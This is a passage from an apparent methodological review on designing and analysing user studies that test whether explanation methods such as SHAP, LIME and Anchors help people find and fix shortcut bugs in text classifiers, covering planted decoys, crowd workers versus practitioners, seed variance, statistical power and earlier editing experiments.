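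Because so much changed at once, we can't tell which change removed the original benefit. The new outcome measure can't fully explain the loss, since accuracy did not improve significantly either. The study also used tabular data and tested decisions about single cases, not text or debugging. But its random condition is a strong argument for including random highlights, because without it the researchers could not have seen that meaningless explanations led to decisions about as good as those made with SHAP.

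### Natural and planted bugs

Researchers can study a bug that a classifier learned from real data, or plant one. With a planted bug, they know which words to ban, and they can test the retrained classifier on the original data, where the planted correlation doesn't hold. But planted bugs can be unrealistically easy to find.

In *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging*, Idahl, Lyu and colleagues (2021) set out requirements for planted bugs in text, which they call decoys. Their paper is a proposal with a small demonstration but no user study.

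The classifier must be able to learn the decoy and have a reason to. A bag-of-words classifier, for instance, can't learn a decoy that depends on word order. Idahl and colleagues describe the strength of a decoy with two numbers:

coverage = texts that contain the decoy / all texts

productivity = largest number of those texts with the same label / texts that contain the decoy

In the earlier example of 1,000 messages, "Posting" appears in 218 from the atheism group and 2 from the Christianity group. Its coverage is 220/1,000, or 22%, and its productivity is 218/220, or 99%. A classifier is likely to learn such a word, but it may ignore a rarer or less reliable one if the other words predict the labels well enough.

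Decoys should also look natural. In an earlier study, researchers inserted the word "text" at a random place in positive film-review sentences and "video" in negative ones, producing sentences such as "the performances take text the movie to a higher level". Anyone who reads a few of these will notice the inserted words. In a debugging study, the control group would then find the bug as easily as the SHAP group, and a useful explanation method would seem to add nothing.

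Idahl and colleagues created a subtler decoy by removing all negative sentences that contained "movie" from the training data. The remaining sentences are ordinary, but all those that contain "movie" have a positive label.

Finally, researchers must check that the classifier has learned the decoy. BERT trained on the altered data scored 47.5% on the test sentences containing "movie", about the same as guessing. Idahl and colleagues suggest looking for a substantial drop in performance on the original dataset, but this may miss a rare decoy. Fewer than 3.3% of the sentences contained "movie". If accuracy on those would otherwise have been 90%, the decoy lowers overall accuracy by only about 1.4 points. A perfect repair would raise it by the same amount, so researchers need to use a more common decoy in the main study or score the affected texts separately.

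Leaving out part of the training data can also produce a flawed classifier, without anyone altering a text. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* trained a naive Bayes classifier to tell history textbooks from computer science textbooks, using only the first 70% of each book and none of the later chapters. The resulting mistakes are realistic, but many will come from unfamiliar vocabulary, which no blacklist can fix.

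The study should use two classifiers, one with a planted bug and one with a natural bug. The planted bug can be a decoy word in the film-review classifier, similar to "movie" but more common. The newsgroup classifier should be trained on messages without headers, so that the natural bug to find is its reliance on posters' names. Many practitioners know the newsgroup data, so the researchers should ask participants whether they have used it and analyze the results separately for those who have.

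Participants must also know enough about the subject to recognize when a classifier relies on the wrong words. Detecting fake hotel reviews suited the study by Arora and colleagues, in which participants had to predict a classifier's output. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni consider this task unsuitable for debugging, because people who can't tell a fake review from a real one can't say which words should count as evidence. Film reviews and newsgroup topics are better in this respect.

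### Which texts to show

Idahl and colleagues criticize earlier evaluations for showing people only texts that contain the bug. A developer cannot select those texts before knowing what the bug is. If every review shown contains "movie" and every explanation highlights it, almost anyone will find the problem. But in a random sample of 20 sentences, the chance that any contains "movie" is less than 50%.

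The study should draw its texts at random from validation data. If it selected them with a method based on SHAP or LIME, the choice of texts would pass information from the explanations to the control group. Such selection methods are worth testing in a separate study.

When the classifier is accurate, a purely random sample contains few mistakes. The original newsgroup classifier is wrong on 6% of messages, so 20 random messages would include about one mistake. Stumpf and colleagues suggest three mistakes in 20, to give people something to correct without destroying their trust. The textbook study had a similar proportion, with three mistakes in each round of 15 texts. The researchers can randomly pick three wrong predictions and 17 correct ones, but they should tell participants that mistakes are overrepresented.

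A set of 20 messages may by chance contain an obvious clue to the bug, or none. Arora and colleagues dealt with this by dividing participants into five cohorts, each with different test reviews. Everyone in a cohort saw the same reviews, whichever explanation they received. A debugging study can do the same by preparing five sets of 20 messages and assigning a fifth of each group to each set. Participants with the same set should see the messages in the same order, as in the textbook study, so that nobody finds the bug sooner just because a revealing message came first.

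### The session

Training comes before the main task and should take the same time in every group. Participants learn what the classifier does, how their edits will change it and, if they have explanations, how to read them. They practice on a different pair of newsgroups, with a different bug, from those in the main task. The control group practices on the same messages as the other groups, but without explanations. Everyone takes a short quiz to check that they understood the training.

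The instructions must state that people will use the classifier on web pages, since a ban that helps there can lower the score on newsgroup messages. Stumpf and colleagues also recommend telling participants that the classifier is well trained but can make mistakes. They leave open whether to give its real accuracy. It is better not to show the real newsgroup score in this study, because it would encourage participants to leave the shortcut alone.

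Half of each group, again chosen at random, writes a blacklist, and the other half edits the training data. Those writing a blacklist can ban up to ten words. Without a limit, the SHAP group might ban more words simply because it sees more of them highlighted, and it would be unclear whether any difference in results came from better choices or longer lists. The limit of ten is a starting point, to be adjusted after a pilot.

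In the data-edit condition, changing individual messages by hand would have almost no effect on a large training set. If a participant removes "Posting" from 20 of the 218 atheism messages that contain it, 198 of the 200 messages that still contain the word are atheism messages. That is 99%, the same as before. Each edit should therefore apply to every training message that matches a search. An edit could delete all messages from a given poster, relabel them, or add a phrase to a chosen set of messages. Participants get ten such edits. They should not be able to remove a word from every message, because for a bag-of-words classifier that is the same as banning the word.

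Ten bans and ten data edits are not equivalent budgets, so researchers should compare SHAP with the control arm within each condition. A comparison between the two conditions would confound the type of edit with the size of the budget.

Arora and colleagues also needed rules against edits that defeat the purpose of the task. They allowed people to rephrase a hotel review but not to change the experience it described, and threw out submissions with half of the original words deleted. A debugging study can reject new labels that plainly contradict a message's text, but it should keep other bad edits because it partly measures the harm that misleading explanations cause.

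For every edit, the software should record the time, the message on the screen, the change, whether the explanation had highlighted the word and whether the participant later undid the change. Participants should also briefly type their reason for the edit. In Arora and colleagues' study, such records showed that the most strongly highlighted fifth of the words received more than 40% of all substitutions, compared with about 20% if editors had ignored the highlighting. If the SHAP group fails to improve the classifier, the records can show whether participants ignored the explanations or edited the wrong words because of them.

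Nobody should see the test web pages, the classifier's predictions on them or any score. A participant who could try a ban, check the web-page score and try again would be fitting the blacklist to the test data. The software should lock the edits before the researchers retrain the classifier or score anything.

One round of editing is enough for a first study. After that round, each participant has a different classifier, so new explanations and edits depend on what that person did before. Real debugging often takes several rounds, and Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni describe an experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues with three. A later study could add rounds once the effect of a single round is clear.

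### One explanation method per person, or several?

In a between-subject study, each participant uses only one kind of explanation. In a within-subject study, each participant uses several, so the researchers can compare the same person's results across explanations. This removes differences in skill between participants from the comparison. It also requires fewer participants, which helps when they are busy engineers.

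In a within-subject study, participants remember the bugs they have already found. Someone who uses SHAP to discover that a classifier relies on a poster's name will also ban the name when she later edits the same classifier without explanations. The study therefore needs a different classifier for each method, with bugs of similar difficulty. It also needs to vary the order of the methods and which classifier goes with each.

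The order in which participants see explanations can affect the results. In the fraud study, the analysts used SHAP before the other explanations and saw the random and irrelevant ones last. Amarasinghe and colleagues note that the analysts may have seemed slower with SHAP than with the random explanations partly because they had learned to ignore unhelpful information by the time they saw the random ones.

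One study had only three analysts, so it had to randomize transactions instead of people. That worked because each decision had its own outcome. A debugging study can't do the same by giving a participant SHAP for ten messages and Anchors for the other ten, because all her edits go into one retrained classifier, and its score can't be divided between the methods.

Between-subject assignment is safer for the main study. If too few practitioners are available, each can debug two classifiers, one with an explanation method and one without, in random order.

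### Practitioners and crowd workers

Crowd workers are much easier to recruit. Arora and colleagues got 173 people to do a 90-minute task for about $4,000 in total. They paid each person $20, plus 10 cents for every correct guess and 20 cents for every flipped prediction. A debugging study can instead base the bonus on the retrained classifier's score, as long as participants learn the amount only after everyone has finished.

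The quality of crowd work varies, so researchers should screen workers. Arora and colleagues accepted only workers with more than 500 completed tasks and an approval rate of at least 99%, and gave them a trial with two reviews. They excluded people who guessed within five seconds, too fast to have read the review, and people who skipped the editing or did it badly. *Argumentative Explanations for Pattern-Based Text Classifiers* (2022) required workers to answer four attention questions correctly before they could start. Screening must come before random assignment, because excluding careless people afterwards can remove more from one group than another, and the groups are then no longer comparable.

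Crowd workers can judge whether a word has anything to do with religion, but most have never trained a classifier. They may not foresee that the model will rely on another word when they ban the first, and they are unlikely to think of adding counterexamples. Practitioners know more about both, so they may find the bug on their own, which would leave less room for explanations to help. A result from crowd workers could therefore overestimate or underestimate how much explanations help practitioners, and there is no simple way to correct it.

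Amarasinghe and colleagues argue that results from convenient substitutes do not carry over to real use, and that an evaluation needs people who do the task in their work. They could find only three such people, who were all the analysts available. Stumpf and colleagues also expect specialists to be hard to recruit, and doubt that other people can adequately stand in for them.

The main comparison of SHAP, Anchors and no explanation should use practitioners, since the question is about them, even if this means dropping other groups. All five groups can be run with crowd workers in the blacklist condition, which is simple enough for them. The researchers should ask the practitioners how often they have trained text classifiers and used SHAP or Anchors, then spread experienced people evenly across the groups, because familiarity with one method would give it an unfair advantage.

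### Simulated users

Before paying participants, researchers can run the study with a program that simulates them. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni describe an example in which Teso and Kersting created an error-free simulated user, whose answers came from an automatic procedure that marked 20% of the words as relevant.

A perfect user of this kind helps researchers test the task. If a program that knows the shortcut uses all ten bans on the right words and the web-page score hardly rises, no explanation can produce a visible improvement, and the researchers need a different bug or a larger budget. The random edits described earlier provide a lower reference score. If the perfect user scores far above it, the task can distinguish good editing from bad.

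But the simulated user already has the knowledge the study is meant to test for. Its success shows that the right edits would work, but not that people reading SHAP's output would make them. The simulated user also never gets tired. Many people in Qu and colleagues' study would probably ban "problems" from a review classifier because the word sounds negative, but it would not.

### Software agents

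A language model that can write and run code is a more interesting substitute because nobody has to give it the answer. *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, August 2026) proposes a benchmark of this kind for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error. The paper gives a design and hypotheses but no results.

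In one proposed test, researchers would deliberately break a learning program and ask a coding agent to repair it. For example, the program might collect treasure on a small grid, but a changed setting makes it undervalue distant rewards, so it settles for small treasures nearby. The coding agent can read the source code, run experiments and retrain the program. It can also use one explanation method as often as it likes within a budget. Its score depends on how much of the lost performance it recovers, and it doesn't have to name the bug.

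The benchmark has two controls that would suit a study of text classifiers. In one, the agent gets no explanation method. Each method's score is its improvement over this control, so the score doesn't include what the agent can do without the method. In the other, the agent gets a plain description of the bug. If it still fails, the difficulty lies in making the repair rather than finding the cause. Researchers could add a small group of participants who receive a description of the classifier's bug.

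Rachum and colleagues plan at least six runs for each combination of bug and method. They predict that some explanations will leave the agent worse off than it would be with no explanation, by directing it to a real symptom that is not the cause. A pilot with SHAP and Anchors could test for the same problem and expose confusing instructions or software faults before any practitioner sees them.

An agent in such a pilot must have the same restrictions as a person. If it can open the whole training set, it can count every word in each category and find "Posting" in seconds. It may also know the bug already, because the newsgroup data and their misleading headers appear in many tutorials. Rachum and colleagues worry about this for their benchmark and plan to test whether the agent can identify a bug from memory. Planting a new decoy in a new dataset would reduce the risk.

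They call their benchmark "a filter, not a substitute" until they have compared it with human judgments, and suggest interviewing about 12 people to do so. They justify the filter by arguing that a method that fails to help a language model is unlikely to help a person. This is doubtful for text classifiers. A capable agent may gain nothing from SHAP because it finds the shortcut unaided, while a person with 40 minutes and 20 long messages might need the help. Failure in the pilot is therefore a weak reason to drop a method from the human study.

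An agent's success is also weak evidence about people. An agent receives SHAP values as numbers, whereas people see them as colors, which they misjudge depending on the word's length and sentiment. An agent can read the thousandth explanation as carefully as the first, but for people the effort of reading so many is one of the main drawbacks of local explanations. An agent's results don't show whether an engineer who finds SHAP's list convincing will stop looking after the first suspicious word.

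## How should performance be measured, and what does a gain or a null result mean?

The effect of an explanation method is the mean performance of its users' retrained classifiers minus that of the control group's. If the SHAP group's classifiers average 71% on the web pages and the control group's average 69%, the effect of SHAP is 2 percentage points.

The effect of explanations is measured against the control group's mean, not the classifier's score before editing. Schoenegger and colleagues acknowledge that a before-and-after comparison mixes this effect with people's growing familiarity with the material. Subtracting the control group's mean removes the part of the gain that comes from familiarity.

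### Debugging as a decision problem

*Explanations are a Means to an End* arrives at the same definition from decision theory. A decision problem has an unknown state, a set of possible actions, a utility function that scores them, and the information the decision-maker has when she chooses. In debugging, the state is the correct labels of the test texts, the action is the debugged model, and the utility is that model's accuracy on those texts. The information is the texts, the predictions and, in some groups, the explanations. In the paper's example, the texts given as information are the test texts without labels, whereas participants in the newsgroup study see validation texts.

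An ideal decision-maker knows how her information relates to the labels and always takes the best action. With information V, her expected score is

R(V) = E[ maxₐ E( u(a, s) | V ) ]

where a is the action, s the state and u the utility. For her, explanations are worth nothing:

R(texts, predictions, explanations) = R(texts, predictions)

The proof works because a fixed procedure computes the explanation from the text and the prediction. Someone who has both and can run the procedure in her head learns nothing from its output, just as someone who has two numbers learns nothing from their sum.

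The ideal decision-maker would learn nothing from SHAP, because she already knows how the classifier behaves. A real developer can learn more from SHAP than from one text and one prediction, because SHAP calls the classifier on thousands of altered texts. But she could make the same calls herself if she had unlimited time, so explanations can only help people because people are limited.

The paper describes two such limits. A person may take in only part of the text, for example by skimming the header of a newsgroup message, and a highlighted "Posting" is then easier to use than the raw message. Or she may understand the evidence but choose badly, and the explanation may help her judge when to trust the prediction. Neither kind of help works for a person with no relevant knowledge unless the explanation contains the answer. For example, someone who has never seen an email header can't tell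 that "Posting" is a bad clue.

The theory also lets us compare an effect with the largest possible gain. In the newsgroup study, that gain is roughly the simulated perfect user's score minus the control group's mean. If the control group averages 69%, the SHAP group 71% and the perfect user 79%, SHAP produced a fifth of the possible gain.

The paper reanalyses an experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, a task people did poorly without help. Highlighting important words raised their accuracy by 10 points (95% confidence interval 7 to 13), but highlighting random words raised it by 7 (3 to 10). The paper also reanalyses two tasks on the sentiment of product reviews, where the explanations added little to what people already used and had effects between −2 and +1 points. It recommends first piloting a task on people without explanations to see how much they could improve.

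### Why average accuracy can mislead

In this invented example, a shortcut points to the correct label in 90% of the test texts. A participant bans it, and the researchers retrain the classifier.

| Test texts | Share of texts | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut holds | 90% | 98% | 91% |
| Shortcut fails | 10% | 40% | 82% |
| All | 100% | 92.2% | 90.1% |

The edit doubles accuracy where the shortcut fails but lowers average accuracy by 2.1 points. In a study that used only the average, this participant would appear to have made the classifier worse.

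Whether the practitioner improved the classifier depends on where people will use it. Average accuracy rises if the shortcut holds in less than about 86% of texts. On web pages where the shortcut holds half the time, accuracy would rise from 69.0% to 86.5%.

Real classifiers show the same trade-off between average and worst-group performance. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of datasets with shifted test data, includes a classifier of toxic online comments that scored 92.2% on average but 56.0% on the worst of its predefined groups of comments. Group DRO, a training method that minimizes the error on the worst group, raised the worst-group score to 70.0%. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) reports the same 70.0% with an average of 89.9%, about two points lower than with ordinary training.

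A debugging study should therefore report three scores together:

- The ordinary score is average accuracy on held-out texts from the same source as the training data. It shows what the edit cost.
- The shifted score is average accuracy on the shifted test set, here the web pages. It should be the main outcome when people will use the classifier on such texts.
- The worst-group score is the accuracy on whichever group of texts the classifier handles worst. For the newsgroup study, the groups could be atheism and Christianity messages with and without a prolific poster's name.

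Researchers who train classifiers to resist shortcuts already report both average and worst-group accuracy, as in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026). Worst-group accuracy can't replace a shifted test set, because it covers only problems that somebody has defined as a group. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025), one training method's worst-group accuracy on pictures of birds was excellent but dropped by about 34.7% when the mix of species within the smallest group changed.

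Worst-group scores are also less precise than overall accuracy because they are computed on fewer texts. *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues, 2021) found that the usual formula for the standard error of a proportion, √[p(1 − p)/n], describes the sampling error of a test score well. The formula gives a standard error of 0.75 points for an accuracy of 90% on 1,600 texts, and 3 points for 82% on a group of 160 texts.

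Taking the minimum biases the score downward. If four such groups all have a true accuracy of 82%, the lowest of their measured scores will average about 79%. Researchers should define the groups before they see any results, collect enough texts for each, and always report the score for the group where the suspected shortcut fails.

A low shifted score may be due to harder texts rather than the shortcut. *WILDS* gives the example of detecting heads of wheat in photographs from different continents. The task is harder for any model where the plants grow more densely. To separate the two causes, *WILDS* trained models on a mixture of old and new data, where there was enough, and tested them on the new kind. The newsgroup study could similarly train a classifier partly on web pages and score it on other web pages. If it reaches 85%, the original classifier's 57.3% was mostly a failure to transfer.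 If it reaches 60%, the web pages are hard and no edit will help much.

### What retrained performance leaves out

Retrained performance reflects what a developer wants more closely than a simulation test does, but it is still a proxy. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) warn against relying on proxies when evaluating explainable AI, and their warning applies here too.

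Accuracy counts every mistake equally, but deleting a job offer is a worse mistake for a spam filter than letting an advertisement through. If the developers know how harmful each kind of mistake is, the score should take that into account, as the revenue measure in the fraud study did. The web pages also represent only one of the places where people might use the classifier, so an edit that improves performance there could reduce it elsewhere.

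The score also doesn't measure whether a practitioner correctly decides against releasing a classifier. She may conclude from SHAP's list that ten bans cannot make it fit for release. That is a valuable use of an explanation, but her classifier will score as badly as one edited by someone who noticed nothing. The researchers can ask each participant whether she would release her edited classifier and compare the answers with the shifted scores.

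### Noise from retraining

Two people who submit the same blacklist can get different scores when the classifier is a transformer, because fine-tuning involves random choices, such as the initial weights of the layer that outputs the category and the order of the training examples. A number called the seed determines these choices. Naive Bayes makes no random choices, so the same training data always produce the same classifier.

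The seed can greatly change accuracy on shifted data even when it has little effect on ordinary test data. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another, changing only the initial weights of the output layer and the order of the training examples. Accuracy on ordinary data was always between 83.6% and 84.8%. On pairs in which the second sentence swaps the subject and object of the first, it ranged from 0% to 66%. If a debugging study had used this task and retrained the model once per participant, accuracy on these pairs could have risen from 0% to 66% even if the participant had made no useful edits.

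Subgroup scores vary in the same way. Across seeds, the *WILDS* toxicity classifier's average accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.1 points, and its worst-group accuracy had a standard deviation of 3.6 points. For another classifier of toxic text, *Your fairness may vary* (2021) reports balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two categories) from 0.79 to 0.80 and a measure of unequal treatment between groups from 0.11 to 0.30.

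Noise depends heavily on the task. Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, fine-tuned RoBERTa with five seeds on each of 13 tasks. The standard deviation of the score was 0.07 points for recognizing duplicate questions, 0.93 for recognizing paraphrases and 18.22 on one small dataset for judging whether one sentence follows from another. (They call these figures variances, but their formula takes the square root.) Smaller datasets tended to be noisier, though the correlation was weak (−0.25). A team therefore has to measure the noise for its own classifier before deciding how many people to recruit.

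Part of the variation is luck with the particular test texts. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) separates this luck from real differences in quality. When networks were trained to convergence, the variance of their true error rates was only a twentieth of the variance of their test scores, and the true error rates had a standard deviation of 0.033 points. After much shorter training, that standard deviation was 0.52 points. A larger test set reduces the luck but not the real differences. McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned for only three passes through the data, and their swings of 66 points are far too large to be explained by the choice of test texts.

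A retrained model's performance varies with the training sample as well as the seed. In five case studies, two of them with BERT, Bouthillier and colleagues found that the choice of training sample caused the most variance. Initial weights generally caused less than half as much, about the same as the order of the examples. They recommend varying as many of these sources as possible. A debugging study can draw a new random sample of the training messages for each retraining and then apply the participant's edits, since a blacklist or a search-based edit can be applied to any sample. This also shows whether an edit to a naive Bayes classifier works only with one particular set of messages.

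Researchers should fix the rule for choosing training settings in advance and apply it to every group. If they choose the settings by accuracy on newsgroup messages, they favor classifiers that use the shortcut. *WILDS* instead uses a shifted validation set whose texts come from different sources than those in the test set.

Each participant's score should be the mean over several retrainings, never the best one. According to *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (2020), the best of many runs scores substantially higher than a typical run, so using the best score would make an arm with more retrainings look better even if its participants were no better at debugging.

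### How many participants?

Power is the probability that a study will detect an effect that really exists. Researchers usually aim for at least 80%. For two groups of equal size, the approximate number of people needed in each is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (σₚ² + σₛ² / m) / d²

Here d is the smallest effect worth detecting, σₚ is the standard deviation between participants, σₛ is the standard deviation between seeds, and m is the number of retrainings per participant. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level and the 0.84 to 80% power.

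Suppose the researchers want to detect a difference of 2 points, and the standard deviation is 2.5 points between participants and 2 points between seeds. If they retrain the model once per participant, the variance is 2.5² + 2² = 10.25, and they need 41 people per arm. Retraining five times per participant and averaging the scores reduces the variance to 6.25 + 4/5 = 7.05, so they need only 28 per arm.

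| Retrainings per participant | People per arm |
|---|---|
| 1 | 41 |
| 5 | 28 |
| 10 | 27 |
| Unlimited | 25 |

With five retrainings instead of one, the study needs 26 fewer people across the two arms, so the extra retraining is well worth doing when the participants are engineers and the classifier trains in minutes. More than five barely helps here because most of the remaining variation is between people. If the seed standard deviation on shifted data were 10 instead of 2, the study would need 417 people per arm with one retraining and 103 with five, and many more retrainings would be worthwhile.

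All these standard deviations are invented, and should be replaced with values measured in a pilot. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card et al., 2020) recommends estimating power by simulation. Researchers write a program that generates a complete dataset with an assumed effect and realistic variation, runs the planned analysis on it, and repeats this thousands of times. The power is the share of runs with a significant result in the right direction. Simulation can handle complications that the formula ignores, such as five sets of messages of unequal difficulty.

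Having each participant debug a second classifier would provide more information about that person than retraining the first one again. *PowerGraph* (2022) discusses how statistical power depends on the number of trials per participant as well as the number of participants. Retraining with the same blacklist is not a new trial, because it doesn't test whether the person would find another bug.

Recruiting more people also can't make up for a small test set, because everyone's classifier is tested on the same texts. Card and colleagues estimated that a standard set of 1,821 film-review sentences could reliably detect a difference between two strong models only if that difference was at least about 1 point.

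### Analyzing the results

A mixed model separates the differences between people from the differences between retrainings. For retraining r of participant p's classifier,

score(p, r) = baseline + arm(p) + message set(p) + u(p) + e(p, r)

The arm term is the effect of the explanation method. The message-set term accounts for the fact that some of the five sets of 20 messages may be more revealing than others. The model could also include a term for experience with text classifiers. The last two terms are random. The term u(p) is how much better or worse participant p did than others in the same situation, and e(p, r) is the noise from one retraining. Card and colleagues recommend such models for human evaluations because people and test items both vary. If everyone has the same number of retrainings, comparing each person's average score gives almost the same answer.

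Treating each retraining as a separate participant would be a serious mistake. With five retrainings per person, each arm has 140 scores but only 28 people. In the example above, the standard error of the effect is 0.71 points. Treating the 140 scores as independent would give a standard error of 0.38 and produce a significant result about 29% of the time when there was no effect, instead of 5%.

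The practitioner study has only three arms (control, SHAP and Anchors), because crowd workers test the random highlights and the global word list. Testing all three pairs of arms at the 5% level raises the chance of at least one false alarm to as much as about 14%. To correct for this with Holm's method, the researchers compare the smallest p-value with 0.05/3, the next with 0.05/2 and the largest with 0.05, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. With p-values of 0.012, 0.030 and 0.20, only the first is significant, because 0.030 is above 0.025.

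Planning for the correction's strictest threshold raises the requirement from 28 to 37 people per arm, or 111 practitioners for one classifier and one type of edit. Studying both blacklists and data edits would take twice as many, so a team that cannot recruit 222 practitioners should assign them all the same type of edit. It should also choose one main outcome in advance, because testing three scores for each comparison would increase the number of tests from three to nine.

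### What could produce a gain

If the SHAP group does significantly better than the control group, domain knowledge alone is unlikely to explain it, because random assignment should put people who recognize a newsgroup header in both groups. One group may still have more of them by chance, so the researchers should adjust for the experience they recorded before the study. They should also check whether the gain comes mostly from experienced people. If it does, SHAP helped them apply knowledge that others lack, and the result won't carry over to beginners.

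Extra attention is a more serious rival explanation for a gain, since random highlights produced most of the benefit in the experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews. The practitioner study has no group with random highlights, but the crowd-worker study does, so it can test this directly. The editing records can add detail. Arora and colleagues found that edits to highlighted words reduced the classifier's confidence more than other edits did. Similarly, if the highlights carry useful information, banning highlighted words should improve the retrained classifier more than banning other words.

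People who see explanations may simply make more edits. Adding the number of edits to the statistical model can distort the result, because the explanations may have caused the extra edits. A safer check is to compare each blacklist with its matched random blacklists. If the SHAP group's margin over its random blacklists is no larger than the control group's margin over its own, the gain probably comes from longer lists.

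Significant gains in small studies can also be exaggerated. With ten people per arm and the same variation as before, an estimated effect has to be about 2.5 points to be significant. If the true effect is 1 point, any significant gain will be more than twice that size. Card and colleagues warn that underpowered studies can even get the direction of an effect wrong.

### What could produce a null result

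A null result can mean that the explanations are useless, but it can also have several other causes, most of which leave evidence that researchers can look for.

| Possible cause | Evidence for it |
|---|---|
| There was no fixable bug | A classifier trained on clean data, or partly on web pages, scores no better |
| The edits were too weak | That classifier scores well, but the perfect user's ten edits achieve little |
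| The control group found the bug unaided | Its mean is close to the perfect user's score |
| The explanations did not show the bug | The shortcut words are rarely among those highlighted |
| People did not act on the explanations | The shortcut words were highlighted, but few people edited them |
| Some people gained and others lost | Scores vary more in the SHAP group than in the control group |
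| There were too few people | The confidence interval includes effects worth having |

The perfect user may fail because the retrained classifier relies on a correlated word after each ban. The researchers should then allow more bans or a different kind of edit. If the explanations never showed the bug, the problem is either the method or the sample of texts, and the researchers can find out which by checking how often the shortcut occurs in the 20 messages. If the explanations showed the bug and people did nothing, the method may still work with a better display or more training for users.

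The last cause is the easiest to check and probably the most common. Card and colleagues examined human evaluations from a 2019 language-processing conference and concluded that the most common design could detect only large differences. Suppose a debugging study estimates that SHAP raises the shifted score by 0.3 points. With 28 people per arm, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −1.1 to 1.7, which rules out the 2-point gain the study was designed to detect. With ten per arm, it runs from about −2.2 to 2.8, so SHAP could still be worthwhile or harmful. Calculating the study's power afterwards from the observed 0.3 points would not settle this, and Card and colleagues advise against it.

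## What happened when people edited words or data after seeing explanations?

Several research teams have shown people explanations of a classifier, let them change it, and measured how well the changed classifier worked. The changes usually improved it. But only one of these teams also had people make the same edits without explanations, and those people's classifiers improved just as much.

### Explanations and editing tools

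*Principles of Explanatory Debugging to personalize interactive machine learning* (Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues, 2015) presented EluciDebug, a naive Bayes message classifier. With each prediction, the program lists the words that influenced it and the share of the training messages in each category, the two factors that naive Bayes combines. Users can correct a message's category, add or remove words, and change how much a word counts.

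Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues report in *No Explainability without Accountability* that people understood EluciDebug and corrected its mistakes better than they did with a system without explanations. But the comparison system also didn't let people give feedback on words, so EluciDebug's users may have done better because they could make more useful edits, whether or not the explanations helped them choose those edits.

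In 2020, Smith-Renner and colleagues tested the effects of explanations and feedback separately. They trained a naive Bayes classifier on 16 emails from the hockey and baseball newsgroups, and it scored 76.5% on 796 test emails. They randomly assigned crowd workers to six groups of about 30. Three groups saw each email with the classifier's three most important words highlighted, and three saw no highlights. Within each set of three, one group gave no feedback, one confirmed or corrected the category of each email, and one named the three words that should matter most. Everyone reviewed the same 20 emails, five of which the classifier had misclassified.

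The researchers applied the feedback after the session. Adding the 20 emails to the training data with a participant's labels raised accuracy to 83.6% on average. Adjusting the weights of the words a participant had named raised it to 86.2%. For both kinds of feedback, the average differed by less than 0.2 points between participants who had seen explanations and those who had not.

The groups were large enough for this null result to make a benefit of 2 points or more unlikely in this task. Judging by the variation between participants' classifiers, the margin of error for the effect of explanations was about 1.4 points for word feedback and 0.7 points for labels. Word feedback beat labels by 2.6 points, so the kind of edit mattered more than the explanations. If only one group in an experiment can edit words, that group could show a gain of that size even if nobody read the explanations.

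The highlights slightly affected which words people named. People who saw them named one of the classifier's top three words 28% of the time, compared with 21% for people who did not.

SHAP might have done better than these highlights. Smith-Renner and colleagues highlighted the words with the largest difference between their probabilities in the two categories, but naive Bayes uses the ratio of those probabilities. Suppose one word makes up 1.0% of the text in baseball emails and 0.6% in hockey emails, and another makes up 0.10% and 0.01%. Their method would highlight the more common word because its difference is larger (0.4 percentage points versus 0.09). But that word favors baseball by less than 2 to 1, while the rarer word favors baseball by 10 to 1. SHAP would normally rank the rarer word higher.

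The bug was also one that people could fix without help. A classifier trained on 16 emails mostly lacks vocabulary, and anyone who follows the two sports can supply words such as "goalie" and "inning" without knowing how the classifier works. A shortcut is harder to remove because a person first has to discover that the classifier uses it. Removing one could not have improved the test results in this experiment, since the test emails came from the same newsgroups as the training emails.

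### Deleting words over three rounds

Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether people could remove shortcuts. They asked crowd workers who knew nothing about machine learning to delete words to improve the newsgroup classifier that scored 57.3% on web pages about atheism and Christianity.

Ten workers took part in the first round. Each saw ten messages with a ten-word LIME explanation per message, and marked the words that the classifier should not use. The researchers deleted each worker's marked words from the training data and retrained, which produced ten different classifiers. In the second round, they showed each classifier to five workers, which produced 50 more, and a third round run the same way produced 250. The workers did not know that the web pages existed.

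Accuracy on the web pages improved, and the classifiers built on different first-round workers' edits became more alike. Workers took an average of 3.6 minutes per round, so three rounds of cleaning took just under 11 minutes.

The experiment compared choosing the ten messages at random with choosing them by SP-LIME. SP-LIME first explains every message and gives each word an importance equal to the square root of its total weight across all the explanations, so a word with a total weight of 9 gets an importance of 3. It picks the message whose explanation has the highest total importance, then repeatedly adds the message that contributes the most importance from words not yet covered. Workers who saw the messages chosen by SP-LIME produced better classifiers than workers who saw random ones.

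Both groups saw explanations, so the experiment cannot show how much the explanations contributed. The workers were also not very selective about which words they deleted. Ten explanations of ten words contain at most 100 different words, so the explanations for each classifier showed at most 300 over three rounds. Workers removed an average of 200 of these words with SP-LIME, or at least two-thirds, and 157 with random messages. A program that deleted every word in the explanations might have done about as well as the workers, and SP-LIME may have done better than random messages partly because it led people to delete more words.

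Some of the workers might also have noticed the odd header lines without the explanations. In another experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained an image classifier on wolves in snow and huskies without snow. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course, and asked how the classifier told the animals apart. Before seeing any explanations, 12 of the 27 had already found the bug by mentioning snow. After seeing which parts of each image had influenced the classifier, 25 mentioned it. The explanations probably helped, although the students were also looking at the same pictures for a second time.

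### How local fixes add up to a worse model

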